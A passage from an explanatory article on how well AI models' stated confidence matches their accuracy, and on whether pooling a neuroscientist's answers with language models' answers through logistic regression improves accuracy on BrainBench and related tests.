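| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 |

The best models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average. The worst model, Flash-Lite, was off by 34 points. It was one of the newest models tested, so newer models aren't necessarily better calibrated. Its stated confidence was also a poor guide to which of its answers were right.

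Stated confidence was much less useful for predicting experimental results. In SciPredict, Sehwag and colleagues had models rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and accuracy stayed at about 20% whatever the rating. The models and the human experts also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' feasibility ratings weren't related to their accuracy.

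Although the models were wrong four times out of five, they did better on the questions that the experts had rated more feasible, so the experts' ratings were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own ratings. Sehwag and colleagues tested only the ratings that the models stated, so token probabilities might have predicted accuracy better.

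## Can a less accurate human improve a team of models?

Adding a neuroscientist's answer improved every team of models that Love's group tested on 100 BrainBench items, even though the neuroscientists were slightly less accurate than the models on average. Yáñez and colleagues published the result in the journal *Patterns* in November 2025. A human probably has much less to add where models lead by a wide margin, as they did on the main BrainBench items.

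A team shows complementarity when it performs better than its best member. Yáñez and colleagues say this requires each member to be right more often when more confident, and the members to make different mistakes.

### Different mistakes and informative confidence

A team gains nothing by combining two members who get the same items wrong. To test whether people and models struggled with the same items, Luo and colleagues ranked the items by difficulty for each. They measured difficulty for people by the share of neuroscientists who answered correctly, and for a model by the perplexity gap, counted as negative when the model was wrong. They then correlated the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

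| Average correlation in difficulty | Items by neuroscientists | Items by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Between humans and a model | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Between two models | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The measured correlations with human scores are probably too low. Only about five people answered each item, so one answer could change an item's score by 20 percentage points, and this noise pulls the correlations towards zero. If half the variation in the human scores were noise, the true correlations would be about 0.21 and 0.38. Those are still far below the correlations between models, so the second condition holds.

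The neuroscientists' confidence predicted their accuracy too, mainly at the top of the scale. In their preprint, Yáñez and colleagues divide the confidence slider into thirds. On the GPT-4 items, the neuroscientists were right 63.2% of the time in the lowest third, 66.5% in the middle and 81.9% in the highest. Their overall accuracy was about 70%.

### How the formula combines answers

The team used logistic regression to combine the answers. For one human and one model, the formula is

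p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(β₀ + β_H·x_H + β_M·x_M)])

Here p is the estimated probability that the first abstract is the original, and the team chooses that abstract if p is above one half. Each x stands for one member's answer, so a larger team has more terms. Each x is positive if the member chose the first abstract and negative if the member chose the second, and its size is the member's confidence (the slider rating for a human, the perplexity gap for a model).

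The regression estimates the weights, β_H and β_M, from items whose answers are known. The weights reflect how reliable each member's confidence has been and put slider points and perplexity gaps on a common scale. The intercept β₀ allows for a bias towards the first abstract, which should be close to zero because the order of the two abstracts is arbitrary.

Suppose β₀ is 0, β_H is 0.02 and β_M is 4 (these weights are invented). A neuroscientist chooses the first abstract with a confidence of 80, which contributes 0.02 × 80 = 1.6. The model chooses the second abstract with a perplexity gap of only 0.15, which contributes −4 × 0.15 = −0.6. The sum is 1.0, so p is 0.73 and the team's choice is the human's. If the model's gap were 0.5, it would contribute −2.0, making the sum −0.4 and p 0.40, so the team's choice would be the model's.

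The human can change the result only when they disagree with the model. The team therefore beats the model if the human is right in more than half of the disagreements where the formula gives the human's answer.

If the team doesn't use confidence, adding a less accurate human to a single model can't improve accuracy. Every x is then either +1 or −1, and the sum, ignoring the intercept, is ±β_H ± β_M. If β_M is the larger weight, the sum always has the same sign as the model's answer, so the team's answer matches the model's on every item and their accuracy is the same.

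### The test on BrainBench

Yáñez and colleagues used three Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and the 100 items that GPT-4 wrote. The neuroscientists had given 503 usable answers to these items, between two and nine per item. Three models and a human can form 15 teams, counting each member alone as a team.

The researchers set aside one item with all its human answers, fitted the weights on the other 99 and predicted the answer to the item they had set aside. They repeated this for every item, so they never tested the formula on an item they had used to fit it.

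The "human" on these teams is whichever neuroscientist answered the question, and all the neuroscientists share a single weight. With only three answers from each person, the researchers could hardly have learned whom to trust more.

Seven of the 15 teams consisted only of models, and adding a human improved all seven. A model also did better with a human partner than with a second model, as expected from the difficulty correlations. More complex formulas, including one with terms for interactions between members, did no better than the simple one.

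The researchers then set every confidence score to 1, so that only the choices counted. Accuracy fell, and teams with a human no longer had a significant advantage over teams without one. *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, a summary from the lead author's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, also says the human helped only when the formula included confidence.

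Part of that result follows from the arithmetic. Three of the seven comparisons were between a single model and the same model plus a human, and without confidence the larger team could only copy its better member. In a team of two models and a human, the formula can at most take a majority vote, so the human matters only when the models disagree. The same items tended to be hard for these models. The test removed the humans' confidence and the models' confidence together. Removing one at a time would show whether the gain depends on people knowing when they are right, on models having low confidence when they are wrong, or on both.

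### How strong is the evidence?

Yáñez and colleagues chose conditions that favoured the human. They used GPT-4's items because the gap between people and models was smaller there, and they left out the models with the best BrainBench scores because "a vastly superior teammate may hinder complementarity". This design is reasonable for testing whether complementarity can happen at all, but it gives little evidence of how often it would happen if a laboratory used the best model available.

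The team could have run a harder test by applying the same formula to the items that neuroscientists wrote, where the models' lead was larger, and including the stronger base models. It already had human answers to those items.

The seven improvements are not independent, because the teams draw on the same three models, answered the same 100 items, and had the same human answers added. If the neuroscientists happened to do well on a few items that were hard for all the models, every team would improve. The main significance test (t = 8.24, p < 0.0001) treats the teams as independent observations, so its p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

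The error bars have a similar problem because they treat the 503 human answers as independent trials, even though a model gives the same answer to an item however many people judged it. For a model that scores 75%, the standard error is about 2 points with 503 independent trials and more than 4 points with 100. Comparing a model with the same model plus a human is more precise, because both are scored on the same items. Resampling whole items would give a realistic margin of error for the improvement.

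The paper shows the teams' accuracies only in charts and reports significance tests in the text. The size of the improvement matters more than its statistical significance to anyone deciding whether it is worth a neuroscientist's time.

### The image test and the Bayesian method

The formula is related to, but simpler than, an image-recognition method developed in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 145 people sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven", and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs sorted the same pictures.

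Their Bayesian method assumes that each member has a hidden score for every category, which tends to be higher for the right one. It estimates how well each member's scores pick out the right category and how strongly the members' scores are correlated. It then calculates which category is most probable, given everyone's answers and confidence. The correlation matters because agreement between two similar members is weaker evidence than between two dissimilar ones. As on BrainBench, humans and machines differed more from each other than among themselves. The correlation was about 0.4 between a human and a machine, 0.7 between two humans, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines.

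Yáñez and colleagues applied their own formula to these images. On the most distorted ones, where most of the programs beat the people, adding a human again improved teams of one or two programs. This time, removing confidence made no difference to the teams with a human, and teams of two programs did slightly better without it. The researchers attribute this to the programs' confidence scores, which were nearly always high and so carried little information.

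A team of two can improve without confidence here, though it can't on BrainBench, probably because this task has more categories. With 16 possible answers, a regression can have separate weights for each, so it can learn that a program often mistakes cats for dogs and give the human's answer more weight in those cases. BrainBench's only options are "first" and "second", so there is no similar pattern to learn.

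Steyvers and colleagues had found that confidence did help on the same images. These are the accuracies of their human-machine pairs, averaged over the five programs:

| Confidence used | Least distorted images | Most distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 93.3% | 74.8% |
| Machine only | 92.8% | 73.8% |
| Human only | 91.1% | 70.1% |
| Neither | 90.1% | 67.4% |

The confidence scores therefore contained information that a suitable method could use. The lack of any effect in the later study was probably due more to the logistic formula, or how it handled the programs' scores, than to the images.

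On BrainBench, the logistic formula beat the Bayesian method across six two-member teams. Yáñez and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian method lost information because it needs confidence in a few levels, which meant reducing the 100-point slider to three. They also kept only 25 samples from each of three runs of the Bayesian estimation, which is very few and may have added noise. On the least distorted images, the two methods tied for teams with a human. The logistic formula's clearest advantage is speed. It takes seconds, while they estimate in their preprint that the Bayesian method would take 12 to 13 days on BrainBench.

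### Why people who take advice from AI often do worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a large review, seems to contradict these results. It analysed 106 experiments that measured the performance of humans, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. The difference, measured in standard deviations as Hedges' g, was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). It was −0.54 where the AI was better than the human, as on BrainBench, and +0.46 where the human was better.

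The combinations outperformed humans working alone (g = 0.64), but that is an easy standard to meet. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person with a more accurate AI can improve by always following its advice, which raises the question of why the person should be involved at all.

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the person had to judge, case by case, when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are worse at judging when the AI is wrong. In one experiment they describe, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%. People who saw the AI's answers reached 69%, so they must have overruled the AI too often when it was right. When the same experiment used photographs of birds, people scored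 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and together they reached 90%.

Love's team used a formula, rather than the human, to make that judgement. The neuroscientists never saw the models' answers. The two sets of findings are compatible because a less accurate person can hold information that the model lacks and still be bad at deciding when to overrule it.

The formula also learned from 99 items with known answers, an advantage most people in the reviewed experiments did not have. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the review and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. The combined effect was 0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When people received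 explanations of the AI's output but no feedback, the effect was clearly negative, at −0.31.

None of those experiments varied feedback alone, so the difference may have other causes. But it makes sense that people can't learn when to trust an adviser if they never find out when the adviser was right. Berger and colleagues also draw the distinction that matters for BrainBench. They say that gains from statistically pooling independent judgments are well documented, but that researchers understand much less about when people gain from interacting with AI output.

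Pooling requires a record of similar questions with known answers, and the weights may not carry over to a new field or model. The human also has to answer before seeing the model's choice, since someone who has seen it will tend to repeat the model's mistakes.

### What is left for the human when models improve

Yáñez and colleagues concede that the benefit may shrink as models improve, and that a model that is never wrong would need no partner. Steyvers and colleagues had earlier used a different standard, under which a human paired with a machine had to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. They found that this happened only when the human and the machine were about equally accurate.

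A calculation gives a sense of how fast the benefit shrinks. Suppose, as in the earlier discussion of perplexity gaps, that each member's evidence follows a bell curve, with positive values pointing to the right answer. Let d be the average of that evidence divided by its standard deviation, so that a d of 0 means 50% accuracy and a d of 1 means 84%. If ρ is the correlation between the human's evidence and the model's, the best possible combination has

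d_team² = (d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ·d_H·d_M) / (1 − ρ²)

This is the two-option case of a result that Steyvers and colleagues derived. For a human who is right 70% of the time, like the neuroscientists on the GPT-4 items, it gives:

| Model alone | Team, if ρ = 0 | Team, if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80.4% | 77.5% |
| 85% | 87.7% | 85.5% |
| 95% | 95.8% | 95.0% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the human adds 2.5 points to the weakest model, half a point to the next and nothing to the strongest. On the items neuroscientists wrote, the best combination would raise the average model's accuracy from 81.4% to about 82% with a correlation of 0.15, and to only 83% with no correlation. An improvement that small would be hard to detect on 200 items.

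These figures probably overstate how much the human helps. A bell curve with 70% accuracy implies that people would get about 56% of answers right in their least confident third and about 86% in their most confident third. The neuroscientists actually got 63% and 82% right, so their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less sharply than the calculation assumes.

Whether models are now too far ahead for a human to help depends on the task. On SciPredict, the test of forecasting new experiments, specialists and models scored about equally, so a human could still be useful there. The specialists' feasibility ratings were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own ratings, so an expert might contribute most by judging when to trust a model's forecast.
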